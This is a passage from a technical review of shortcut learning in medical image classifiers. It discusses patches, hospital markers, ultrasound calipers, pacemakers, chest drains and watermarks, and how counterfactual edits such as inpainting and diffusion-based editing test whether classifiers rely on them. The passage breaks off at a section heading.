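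In a similar case with the same difficulty, *S²COPE* filtered patched images out of the training data instead of inpainting them, then retrained only the probe. The error rate after inserting a patch fell from 74.9% to 59.9%, which is still high. The filter had found 83.4% of the images with artifacts, so the probe could still have learned from the remaining one in six or so. The underlying vision-language model was also unchanged, so it could still pass information about the patches to the probe.

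Retraining the same VGG16 without the patched images, instead of inpainting them, would show whether traces left after inpainting matter. If sensitivity still fell by about 33 points, the cause would have to be the unfamiliar object or the pasting. The result would also help decide whether to use the classifier retrained on inpainted images as a baseline, because subtracting its gap from the original classifier's makes sense only if its gap does not come from a shortcut.

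### Penalizing the patch during training

Rieger and colleagues left the patches in the images and changed the training objective. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits the network's raw scores into a part due to the patch's pixels and a part due to everything else. Training then minimizes

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{explanation error},$$

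where the explanation error grows as the patch contributes more to the prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. The network can lower the total by classifying lesions correctly without using the patch.

On test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 and the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.61. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of malignant predictions that are correct. Leaving the patched images out of training is much simpler and gave an AUC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.59, so it achieved over half of CDEP's improvement in F1. Heat maps also showed that the patches were less important to the CDEP network's predictions.

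These results do not measure how much the network still relied on patches, because no test image combined a patch with a malignant lesion. The VGG16 experiment shows that such a test set can miss a large difference between classifiers. On the full set of unedited images, the original and retrained classifiers performed almost alike, with sensitivities of 0.902 and 0.868 and specificities of 0.750 and 0.775. When patches were pasted beside the malignant lesions, the original classifier detected 19% of the lesions and the retrained classifier detected 51%.

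CDEP performed worse than expected in a later comparison, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023). The comparison used a different network and a different measure of performance, and either may explain the result. The paper also notes that masks of the patches don't capture every misleading correlation in these images. A network could therefore ignore the patches completely and still use other features to recognize the photographs they came from.

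## Hospital markers and printed text on medical scans

A network can use artifacts in a chest X-ray to recognize which hospital it came from. One such artifact is the laterality marker, a small metal "L" or "R" that technicians place at the edge of the image to show which side of the patient is which. Another is the text that some machines print on the image. Both often differ between hospitals.

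When researchers pool images from hospitals with very different disease rates, the hospital itself predicts disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. By a rough calculation from the published rates, nearly three quarters of the possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient had the sick one from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so the hospital alone ranked those pairs correctly.

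A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. Networks trained on only one hospital's images did about as well on that hospital's test images (0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH). Pooling therefore hardly improved pneumonia detection within either hospital, and much of the high pooled AUC came from telling the hospitals apart.

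To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When 9.9% of patients at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images.

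Zech and colleagues did not erase or move any markers, and erasing them might have changed little. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Markers strongly influenced its predictions, but other parts of the image were also informative. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. A network could therefore still rely on the hospital's identity even if erasing a marker barely changed its predictions. Inserting another hospital's marker is a different test, because the marker then conflicts with the other cues.

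### Swapping markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Many early COVID-19 detectors learned from data in which the source of an image almost completely determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. In their first dataset, the COVID-19 images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and nearly all the others came from NIH. In their second, each class came from a different collection from the Valencia region of Spain.

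To find out what distinguished the classes, they trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators. One generator makes negative X-rays look like COVID-19 X-rays and the other does the reverse. Training also requires that applying both generators in turn restores the original image, which discourages unnecessary changes. The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist might expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

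The classifiers usually assigned the transformed images to the opposite class. Their AUC fell from about 0.99 on the original images to between 0.11 and 0.14, where 0 would mean that they ranked every negative image above every positive one. This shows that the generators changed most of what the classifiers used. It can't show how much the markers contributed, because the generators also changed the lungs.

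DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image and left the rest of each image unchanged. They also tested body position, since patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the COVID-19 images. For this test, they copied the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners. As controls, they made 1,000 edits of the same size with randomly chosen patches. The probabilities and control counts in the table below were calculated from the published log odds (logits) and p-values.

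| Edit | Log odds of COVID-19 | Probability | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

In the second row, a marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. But none of the three edits would change the predicted class at a threshold of 50%, so a flip rate would not have shown any of the three effects. In the first and third rows, the predicted probability differs by only about one percentage point.

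The random patches show that the network wasn't responding to just any pasted rectangle. But many of them would have contained ordinary tissue rather than a bright letter near the edge of the image. Pasting in a marker of a different style, one equally common in both classes, would have tested more directly whether the network responded to the hospital's style or to any letter.

The marker result also comes from a single pair of images, whose markers stood out in heat maps of the network's predictions. In a second pair, the heat maps did not highlight the markers, and swapping them changed the log odds by less than 0.1 in both images. Random patches often had larger effects. So markers can strongly affect this network's predictions, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do. The shoulder result is slightly better supported because a second image gave a rise of 5.4.

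### What the external test missed

Testing on another hospital's data revealed part of the problem without any image editing. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from the same sources and 0.70 on the second dataset. Networks trained on the second dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from their own sources and 0.76 on the first dataset. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the networks lost roughly half of their apparent advantage over chance when tested on the other dataset. Relabeling the second dataset to count only cases with visible signs of COVID-19 did not eliminate the drop.

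The networks' remaining performance on the external images could still depend on shortcuts that both datasets share. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in shoulder position in both datasets, so a network that used it could do well on the external images too. They also trained networks to recognize the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these reached AUCs of at least 0.949 on the other dataset.

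A shortcut helps on an external test only if the feature also correlates with disease in the same direction there. By the paper's counts, women were less common in the COVID-19 collection in both datasets, so relying on sex could have helped. Relying on beam direction would have hurt, because front-to-back X-rays were less common in the COVID-19 collection than among the negative images in the first dataset (26% versus 40%) but more common in the second (58% versus 5%). Moving the shoulders within one image can reveal reliance on them even when the correlation is the same everywhere, which an external test can miss.

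### Symbols that agree or conflict with the diagnosis

Hospitals that use different markers also differ in many other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding an artificial mark, because they control how it correlates with disease. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) assigned a different symbol to each of five chest conditions and watermarked the symbols onto training X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. They selected 90% of the images for marking. Of the selected images, 90% received the symbols for the conditions that were present, and the other 10% received the symbols for the conditions that were absent.

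For testing, they used three versions of 234 X-rays from another collection, CheXpert. One version was clean. In the "Shortcut" version, every image that showed the condition had its symbol. In the "Adversarial" version, every image without the condition had the symbol instead.

A network that treats the symbol as evidence of disease should improve on the Shortcut version and get worse on the Adversarial one. If the symbols merely disturbed the network, perhaps by covering part of a lung, performance would tend to fall on both marked versions. A test with only the Adversarial version could not distinguish these explanations.

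The same pattern could also arise if a network raised its score for any unfamiliar object, as one of Pewton and colleagues' networks did for dark corners. To rule this out, researchers need a reference model that should not have learned the shortcut, in this case a network trained on the same X-rays without symbols. The table gives AUCs averaged over the five conditions.

| Model | Clean | Shortcut | Adversarial |
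|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained without symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Supervised, trained with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, after further training on clean images | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Self-supervised, trained without symbols | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| Self-supervised, trained with symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| The same, after further training on clean images | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

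The supervised reference model's results were nearly identical on all three versions, so the symbols neither hid much nor looked like disease. The supervised network trained with symbols ranked almost every pair correctly when the symbols agreed with the diagnosis and almost every pair incorrectly when they conflicted. But it did as well as the reference model on clean images, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the shortcut. About a fifth of the training images had no symbols or the wrong ones, so training may still have favored learning the real signs of disease.

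The self-supervised model used CLIP, a method that needs no diagnostic labels and trains a network to match images with text, in this case X-rays with radiologists' reports. Palepu and Beam expected the model to ignore the symbols because the reports don't mention them. But its AUC dropped to 0.165 on the Adversarial images, so it had learned the shortcut too, though less completely than the supervised network.

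The two differed much more after further training on clean images, a random 1% of CheXpert's training set. The self-supervised model's Adversarial AUC rose to 0.648, while the supervised network's barely changed. Part of this difference may come from the procedure, because the self-supervised model received a new final layer before the extra training, while the supervised network kept its old one, which had already learned to predict diagnoses from the symbols. The comparison would be fairer if both had received a new final layer.

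### Erasing text from ultrasound images

Doctors often add text and calipers, which are marks at the two ends of a measurement, to ultrasound scans of a fetus. Both can reveal which part of the body the scan shows. This is a problem for a classifier that should sort scans into head, abdomen, femur and other, because doctors haven't added them yet during a live examination.

In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained such a classifier on marked scans. It was 97.0% accurate on other marked scans and 85.6% accurate on scans that never had marks. Some of the difference comes from image quality, because these are different scans and doctors tend to mark their best ones. The researchers then erased the marks from the training scans in six ways and retrained the classifier each time. They tested each version on the same unmarked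 scans and on a collection from another country.

| Method used on the training scans | Unmarked scans, same source | Scans from another country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black boxes | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Random noise matched to nearby pixels | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Interpolation from nearby pixels | 93.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast marching, a standard inpainting method | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| Image generator (GAN) | 92.7% | 80.4% |
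| Neural network (U-Net) | 93.8% | 79.4% |

Every method helped on unmarked scans from the same source, and simple interpolation did as well as the best neural network. Black boxes helped least, though they gave about three quarters of the largest improvement. They hide the words but leave the position and size of each mark visible, which can still be a clue to the body part.

Simple methods were enough partly because the marks were easy to find. Those on the scan itself were always yellow in the training set, so a color threshold could detect them. Mikolaj and colleagues also point out that the neural networks regenerate the whole image, while the simple methods replace only the marked areas. The U-Net learned from scans filled by interpolation, so it was unlikely to do much better than interpolation.

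The fills also didn't need to look realistic, because the unmarked test scans had no fills. A paired test compares the model's predictions on a filled image and its original, and a black box would be a new object in the filled image that could itself change the prediction. A method's success in cleaning training data is therefore no evidence that it is good enough for measuring a prediction gap.

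None of the methods clearly helped on the scans from another country. That collection also covered earlier stages of pregnancy and probably had a different mix of scans in the "other" class. These differences may have mattered more than the marks. When the training data already included some unmarked scans, all six methods gave lower accuracy on the foreign scans than leaving the marks in, but the drop was statistically significant only for black boxes and the U-Net.

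### The same scan before and after marking

A screen recording of an ultrasound exam can also supply a counterfactual pair without digital editing. The doctor freezes the picture before placing the calipers, so the recording contains the same scan with and without them. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) used 110 such recordings in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* to test a network that outlines organs. They compared its outlines before and after marking using the Dice score, a measure of overlap that is 100% for identical outlines.

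The overlap averaged 82% for the cervix and 89% to 95% for the head, abdomen and femur. For a network trained on scans with the marks inpainted, the overlap was 97% for the cervix and 95% to 98.5% for the others. The underlying picture hadn't changed, so a second exposure or an inpainting error can't explain the first network's instability.

The recordings don't show which outline was more accurate. To measure accuracy, Lin and colleagues compared the first network's outlines on marked test scans with a doctor's, then inpainted the marks and repeated the comparison. Accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points, least for the femur and most for the head. The inpainting itself could have caused some of this drop, but the recordings suggest that the marks probably had an effect too.

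### Models that also read text

A vision-language model receives written text alongside the scan, so words can influence it even when none appear on the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave a medical model questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. It answered 55.3% correctly, a higher score than two systems that also received the images. On questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%.

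Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, varied the patient's history, the wording of the prompt, and the match between image and text. The text dominated the models' decisions even when the image contained relevant evidence.

These experiments changed the accompanying text, not markers or words printed on the scan, but they suggest a precaution for testing printed marks in such models. If a model mostly answers from the prompt, erasing a hospital marker will hardly change its output, which could be mistaken for resistance to the shortcut. Image generators can also attempt to remove the disease but keep the marker, and this second edit would help show whether the model is using the scan at all.

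## Pacemakers and chest drains edited with diffusion models

A medical device on an X-ray is much harder to separate from the rest of the image than a colored patch in a photograph, which researchers can cut out and paste into another photograph. A pacemaker looks like a small box near the collarbone, with wires that run to the heart. A chest drain appears as two thin parallel lines, pointing toward the top of the chest if it drains air and toward the bottom if it drains fluid. X-rays pass through the whole body, so a device overlaps in the image with the ribs, heart and lungs in front of or behind it. Researchers who erase a wire therefore have to reconstruct whatever it crosses, and any wire they add has to follow a route that fits the patient's anatomy.

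Recent work on pacemakers and chest drains mostly uses diffusion models, a type of image generator. Their edits can look realistic, but diffusion models are often trained on the same kind of hospital data as the classifiers being tested, so when they edit a device they may also change the disease associated with it.

### How diffusion editing works

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. During training, a program mixes noise $\epsilon$ into a clean image $x_0$:

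$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the image gradually disappears. The network learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

Researchers can edit a real X-ray by adding only part of the noise, enough to obscure details such as wires but not the overall shape of the chest. They then denoise the image while steering it toward a target, such as "no pacemaker", with a text prompt or a classifier. Adding more noise gives the generator more freedom to remove the device, but also to change other parts of the image. To limit those changes, the program can restore the original image outside a mask at each step, with noise added to match that step.

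### Steering with a device classifier

Weng and colleagues steer the denoising with a classifier that detects the device. This guiding classifier is separate from the disease classifier they want to test. At each step, their method, FastDiME, shifts the image against the gradient

$$g = \nabla\left(\lambda_c L_{\text{device}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{pixel}} + \lambda_p L_{\text{feature}}\right).$$

$L_{\text{device}}$ is large while the guiding classifier's prediction still differs from the target. $L_{\text{pixel}}$ measures how much the pixels differ from the original, and $L_{\text{feature}}$ does the same for features from a pretrained network. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. For medical images, Weng and colleagues used $\lambda_c = 1$, $\lambda_1 = 50$ and $\lambda_p = 0$.

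The guiding classifier needs a clean image to give useful gradients, but the image is still noisy at this stage. An earlier method, DiME, ran a complete denoising process at every step to get one, so its cost grew with the square of the number of steps. FastDiME rearranges the noising formula to estimate the clean image directly from the predicted noise $\bar\epsilon$:

$$\bar x_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\bar\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

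It computes the gradient on this estimate and applies it to the noisy image. Editing 1,000 photographs of faces took about 46 minutes, compared with 12 hours for DiME.

FastDiME also makes its own mask. It compares $\bar x_t$ with the original, selects the pixels that differ by more than a threshold, and enlarges the selected areas. If $M_t$ is 1 inside these areas and 0 elsewhere, the masked image is

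$$x_t' = M_t \odot x_t + (1-M_t)\odot x_t^{\text{orig}},$$

where $x_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the original with the same amount of noise and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask can change from step to step. It comes into use only halfway through, because the early estimates are too blurred to show where the device was.

In a test on pacemakers, the mask reduced the average change per pixel by 17% without changing the effect on the guiding classifier. Repairing the image after the edit is less reliable. When Weng and colleagues edited smiles on faces and then inpainted the areas that should not have changed, the share of successful edits fell from 99.8% to 64%. The inpainting was unguided, so it could bring the smile back.

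A mask that the editing method generates itself limits how much of the image changes, but if the generator alters the lung along with the drain, the mask will include both. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the guiding classifier only on patients with the disease, so that it could not use the disease as a sign of the device.

### Testing the test with graded bias

To check whether the resulting gaps measure shortcut reliance, Weng and colleagues planted shortcuts of different strengths by training disease classifiers on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the disease had the artifact. The 50% sets were balanced, so the artifact carried no information about the disease. They ran each classifier on real test images and on versions with the artifact added or removed.

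Each signed gap is again the score with the artifact minus the score without it. For added artifacts, this reverses the sign of the published gap.

| Artifact and diagnosis | Diseased training cases with the artifact | Absolute gap | Signed gap, artifact removed | Signed gap, artifact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.36 | +0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
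| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.13 | +0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 100% | 0.19 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.10 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The absolute gap grows with the planted bias for all three artifacts, as expected, but it doesn't start from zero. The balanced classifiers had no reason to learn the shortcut, and their signed gaps are close to zero. Yet their absolute gap is a third of the gap at full bias for pacemakers and nearly half for rulers. A researcher who tested only one classifier and found an absolute gap of 0.12 could easily mistake it for evidence of a shortcut.

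The signed gaps detect a moderate bias better than the absolute gap does. Half of the test images had the artifact, so the average of the two signed gaps is the overall effect. For pacemakers, this average rises from 0.005 in the balanced classifier to 0.085 at 75%, while the absolute gap rises only from 0.12 to 0.15. For rulers, the average rises from about zero to 0.05, while the absolute gap barely changes.

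Removing a ruler raised the balanced ruler classifier's malignancy score by 0.04, and adding one raised it by 0.03. A response to rulers would normally move the score in opposite directions, so the classifier may have been responding to something that both edits introduced. An editing effect of this size would also explain why adding a ruler changed the score of the classifier trained at 75% much more than removing one did.

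### Why the gaps for different devices aren't comparable

The gaps are larger for pacemakers than for drains, but this may be because the edits removed pacemakers more completely, rather than because classifiers rely on them more. In a separate test on images that had the artifact, removing it changed the artifact classifier's confidence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers, 0.37 for rulers and 0.22 for drains. Many drains may therefore have been only partly removed, which could explain why drain removal shifted even the fully biased classifier by just 0.04. Weng and colleagues found that most failed edits occurred because the guidance stopped once the guiding classifier changed its prediction, which can happen while parts of the device are still visible.

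Errors in the drain labels could also shrink the gap, because adding a drain to an image that is labeled "no drain" but already has one will change little. The dataset had drain labels only for patients with disease, so Weng and colleagues trained another network on 3,543 labeled images and used its most confident predictions for the rest. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a similar workaround for another X-ray collection, with a drain classifier that reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images.

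### Removing the disease and keeping the drain

Researchers can also erase the disease and leave the artifact in place. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) started with X-rays that showed both a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and a chest drain, and edited out the pneumothorax. A classifier that detects the pneumothorax should change its prediction to negative, while one that relies on the drain should not.

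The edits produce images that matter clinically, because doctors need to know whether a lung has re-expanded while the drain is still in. Such images were rare in the data, with only 16 in the real test set. All the edited images should be negative, so the correct answer for each is known.

The editing method uses two masks, both drawn in advance. The edit mask covers the region that must change, here the pneumothorax. The keep mask covers the region that must stay the same, here the drain. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise once with the text prompt ($\epsilon_{\text{cond}}$) and once without it ($\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$). RadEdit combines them as

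$$\epsilon_t = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + m_{\text{edit}} \odot w\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}),$$

with $w = 15$, so the prompt strongly affects the edit region and has no direct effect elsewhere. The prompt was "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a standard phrase for a normal X-ray. After each step, the program restores the noised original inside the keep mask:

$$x_{t-1}^{\text{new}} = x_{t-1} + m_{\text{keep}} \odot \left(x_{t-1}^{\text{orig}} - x_{t-1}\right),$$

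where $x_{t-1}^{\text{orig}}$ comes from the original image. The area outside both masks can change slightly to match its surroundings. Without this freedom, a visible border can appear at the edge of the edit mask.

RadEdit's keep mask protects a thin drain well, but the protection may be imperfect because RadEdit works on a compressed version of the image in which each cell represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

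Pérez-García and colleagues then filtered out poor edits with BioViL-T, a model that turns X-rays and report texts into vectors. For each edit, they computed

$$S = \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|},$$

where $\Delta I$ is the change in the image vector and $\Delta T$ is the change in the text vector from "Pneumothorax" to the normal phrase. A score of 1 means that the image changed in the same direction as the text. They discarded edits with scores below 0.2, which left about 630 images.

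The filter mainly checks whether the disease seems to be gone. Pérez-García and colleagues note that it doesn't detect some common editing flaws and that BioViL-T may be biased. For example, if BioViL-T treats a drain as a sign of pneumothorax, it could give low scores to good edits that keep the drain.

### What the robust predictors show

Pérez-García and colleagues ran this test on pneumothorax and COVID-19. For COVID-19, they took the positive and negative X-rays from different sources, as DeGrave and colleagues had done, and erased only the signs of the disease. For each disease, they compared a biased predictor with a more robust one. The accuracies below are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations.

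| Disease | Predictor | Real test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Biased | 99.1% ± 0.2 | 5.5% ± 2.1 |
| COVID-19 | Robust | 74.4% ± 3.0 | 76.0% ± 7.7 |
| Pneumothorax | Biased | 93.3% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 3.7 |
| Pneumothorax | Robust | 93.7% ± 1.3 | 81.7% ± 7.1 |

The biased predictors classified 94.5% of the edited COVID-19 images and 82.1% of the edited pneumothorax images as positive. On their own, these results could mean that the edits had failed to remove the signs of disease, in which case "positive" would be a reasonable prediction.

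The robust predictors' results make this explanation less likely. If the edits had left obvious signs of disease or introduced flaws that resemble it, these predictors should also have classified most of the images as positive. The robust COVID-19 predictor did about as well on the edited images as on the real ones. The robust pneumothorax predictor lost 12 points, which could reflect faulty edits or, as Pérez-García and colleagues think more likely, some remaining reliance on drains.

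This evidence is incomplete because all the edited images are negative. A predictor that missed 76% of real COVID-19 cases would score 76% on the edited images even if the edits had changed none of its predictions. The robust predictor's accuracy on real images makes a miss rate that high unlikely, but it may still have missed some of these cases before the edits. Running it on the same X-rays before and after editing would show how many of its predictions the edits changed.

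The two reference models also differ in quality. The robust COVID-19 predictor was trained on positive and negative images from the same source, which removed most of the hospital cues. The robust pneumothorax predictor used a different dataset and architecture from the biased one, and it was trained to outline pneumothoraxes and drains as well as to classify images. Any of these differences could have made it less sensitive to editing flaws.

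Memorization may also have contributed to the result. There were 2,774 edited COVID-19 images, but the test and validation sets contained only 728 images from the positive source. If each X-ray yielded one edited image, the biased predictor had been trained to label at least 2,046 of the originals as positive. The robust COVID-19 predictor was trained on the same positive collection and still did well, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the result.

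The biased pneumothorax predictor relied on something that stayed in the image, but even with perfect edits, this design can't show whether that was the drain, another tube or the patient's position. Removing the drain from the edited images as well and comparing the predictions would isolate the drain's contribution.

### Adding pacemakers to healthy chests

Pérez-García and colleagues also used RadEdit to add pacemakers to X-rays and test networks that outline the lungs. They placed the edits inside the known outlines of healthy lungs, so the same outlines stayed correct after editing. For one network, trained on 911 mostly healthy X-rays, adding the pacemakers lowered the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, from 97.4 to 85.0. The network tended to trace around the pacemaker, as if the device were outside the lung.

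A second network was trained on about 169,000 X-rays with many kinds of abnormality. Its score fell from 95.5 to 87.3, a drop about two thirds as large as the first network's, despite its much more varied training. The editing itself may have caused some of the drop, or pacemakers may make outlining harder. Adding fluid to the lungs with the same method lowered the second network's score by only 1.6 points, so diffusion editing does not always have a large effect.

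### When the generator learns the same correlation

Pérez-García and colleagues introduced the keep mask because their generator, trained on 487,680 chest X-rays from three collections, had learned to associate drains with pneumothorax. When they edited images with the text prompt alone, removing a pneumothorax often also removed the drain. Removing COVID-19 also removed the marker showing the side of the body and changed how much of the patient was visible.

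A diffusion model that erases a chest drain along with the pneumothorax can make a biased classifier look sound. If the classifier relies entirely on drains, its prediction changes from positive to negative because the drain is gone, but it appears to be responding to the removal of the pneumothorax.

If an edit meant to remove only the chest drain also removes the pneumothorax, even a classifier that ignores drains will give a lower pneumothorax score, and the prediction gap will overstate its reliance on the shortcut.

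Some unwanted changes may have a cause other than learned correlations. The generator was not trained on the two collections that Pérez-García and colleagues were editing. They suggest that it may have shifted these images toward the style of its training data, much like a program that translates one kind of picture into another. In one example, editing with the prompt "No pneumothorax" failed to remove the pneumothorax, made the drain look like a wire, and changed the patient's heart and arms.

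DiffEdit, an existing method, uses the generator to predict where to edit by comparing the original prompt with the new one. Its masks for pneumothorax often included the drain and had a Dice score of only 18.4 against the hand-drawn ones, so reliable masks still required human work.

Some artifacts can't be masked because they can affect every part of the image. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) changes the apparent scanner type, for example, so the generator has to keep the patient's anatomy separate from the scanner's effects.

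### A classifier that still reports removed devices

In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) removed devices by changing only the text prompt, from "with lots of medical devices" to "without medical devices". They used no masks or guiding classifier. They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a generator for ordinary images, on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays. CheXpert has labels rather than written descriptions, so they turned the labels into captions such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly".

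Kumar and colleagues checked the edits with a classifier that detects devices, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and an enlarged heart. It still reported devices in some edited images. They attribute this to the correlation between devices and effusion. On this reading, the classifier had learned to infer devices from the fluid, which was still there. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes another text-guided X-ray editor, argues more generally that classifiers trained on several findings can use one finding as a shortcut for another.

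The edits may also have been incomplete. In an image with several tubes, for example, PRISM rebuilt the area behind them incorrectly. A classifier might detect traces of a device that a person would overlook, in which case its prediction would be at least partly correct. It could also have used other signs that the patient was seriously ill, such as being X-rayed in bed. Removing the devices from an X-ray with no effusion would help separate these explanations, because if the classifier still detected devices, the fluid could not be the reason.

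These cases seem to have been exceptions. In the same paper, removing devices changed the classifier's device prediction by 0.845 on average, which would be impossible if the classifier usually still detected them. This average would be less informative if it came from the retrained classifier, which had already learned from PRISM's edits.

Kumar and colleagues retrained the classifier with these edited images added to the training data. In their examples, it then recognized that the devices were gone, which they take as a sign that it had learned what devices really look like. It might instead have learned that traces of PRISM's editing mean "no device". Accuracy on real test images rose from 0.86 to 0.88 for devices and from 0.80 to 0.88 for effusion, so the added images seem to have helped, but this doesn't show which cues the classifier now uses to detect devices.

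In PRISM, Kumar and colleagues passed images through the generator without changing the prompt, and the classifier's logits barely changed. If they repeated this with the retrained classifier on images that still had devices, a drop in the device score would show that the classifier was responding to traces left by the generator.

PRISM's edits changed other features of some images. When it removed an enlarged heart, it also removed the pacemaker but left other tubes and stickers. It left the pacemaker in place when it removed an effusion, which suggests that the generator had learned the specific link between pacemakers and heart disease. In another image, removing the devices made the patient look more female. The generator also garbled small text in the corners of X-rays, so an edit meant to remove a pacemaker could also damage a hospital label.

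### Later ways to control and check the edits

Xing and colleagues (2026) generated chest X-rays using explicit variables, such as whether a device is present, instead of text prompts. They trained a generator on one large dataset and then adapted it to BRAX, a dataset with device labels. When they switched the device variable, a separate classifier's output matched the new value in 72.9% of cases. If the other 27% of edits had changed nothing, the measured gap between a model's predictions with and without the device would be only about three quarters of the true gap. The classifier also makes mistakes, so the actual failure rate could be higher or lower.

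Xing and colleagues also adapted a version of RadEdit so that it no longer needed masks. When they added or removed effusions, the mask-free version's edits had the intended effect in 68.2% of cases, compared with 56.6% for the masked version. But the masked version preserved the original images better, with a perceptual distance of 0.107 from the originals after each edit was reversed, compared with 0.174 for the mask-free version. Leaving out the masks saves a great deal of manual work, but better preservation may justify that work when measuring a prediction gap.

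General-purpose editors are another option. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) describes using one, Nano Banana, to remove printed labels and side markers from X-rays. Such an editor may be less likely to have learned that drains go with collapsed lungs, but it may also have learned less about what belongs behind a drain.

With any of these editors, it would help to check what else changed. Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, used a diffusion model to make effusions gradually worse and a classifier to track 14 other findings, including medical devices. A penalty discouraged the editor from changing those findings. To test whether a model relies on a device, researchers could instead remove the device and track the disease.

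This check is unreliable if the tracking classifier itself uses drains to detect pneumothorax, because its pneumothorax score will fall when the drain disappears, even if the lung has not changed. A perfect edit would then look faulty, and penalizing the change in score would make the editor less likely to remove the drain completely. The tracking classifier therefore needs to be one that has not learned the shortcut, or a radiologist could check a sample of the edits instead.

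## Watermarks overlaid on ImageNet photographs

A watermark is much easier to add to a picture than a pacemaker or a chest drain. A program can print the same semi-transparent text on thousands of photographs without a generator, which might change other parts of the picture. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) used such an overlay to test about 30 image classifiers for a shortcut they had found in ImageNet. Researchers widely use ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, to train and compare classifiers.

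Many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class, meaning cardboard boxes, have a Chinese watermark across the middle with the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. None of the 50 carton photographs in the validation set has one. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified only 48% of those 50 correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images.

We'd expect a low score if the network relied on the watermark, but cartons may also just be hard to recognize. Heat maps of the network's predictions highlighted the watermarks in the training photographs, but these were also hard to interpret because the watermark usually lies on top of the carton.

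### The overlay

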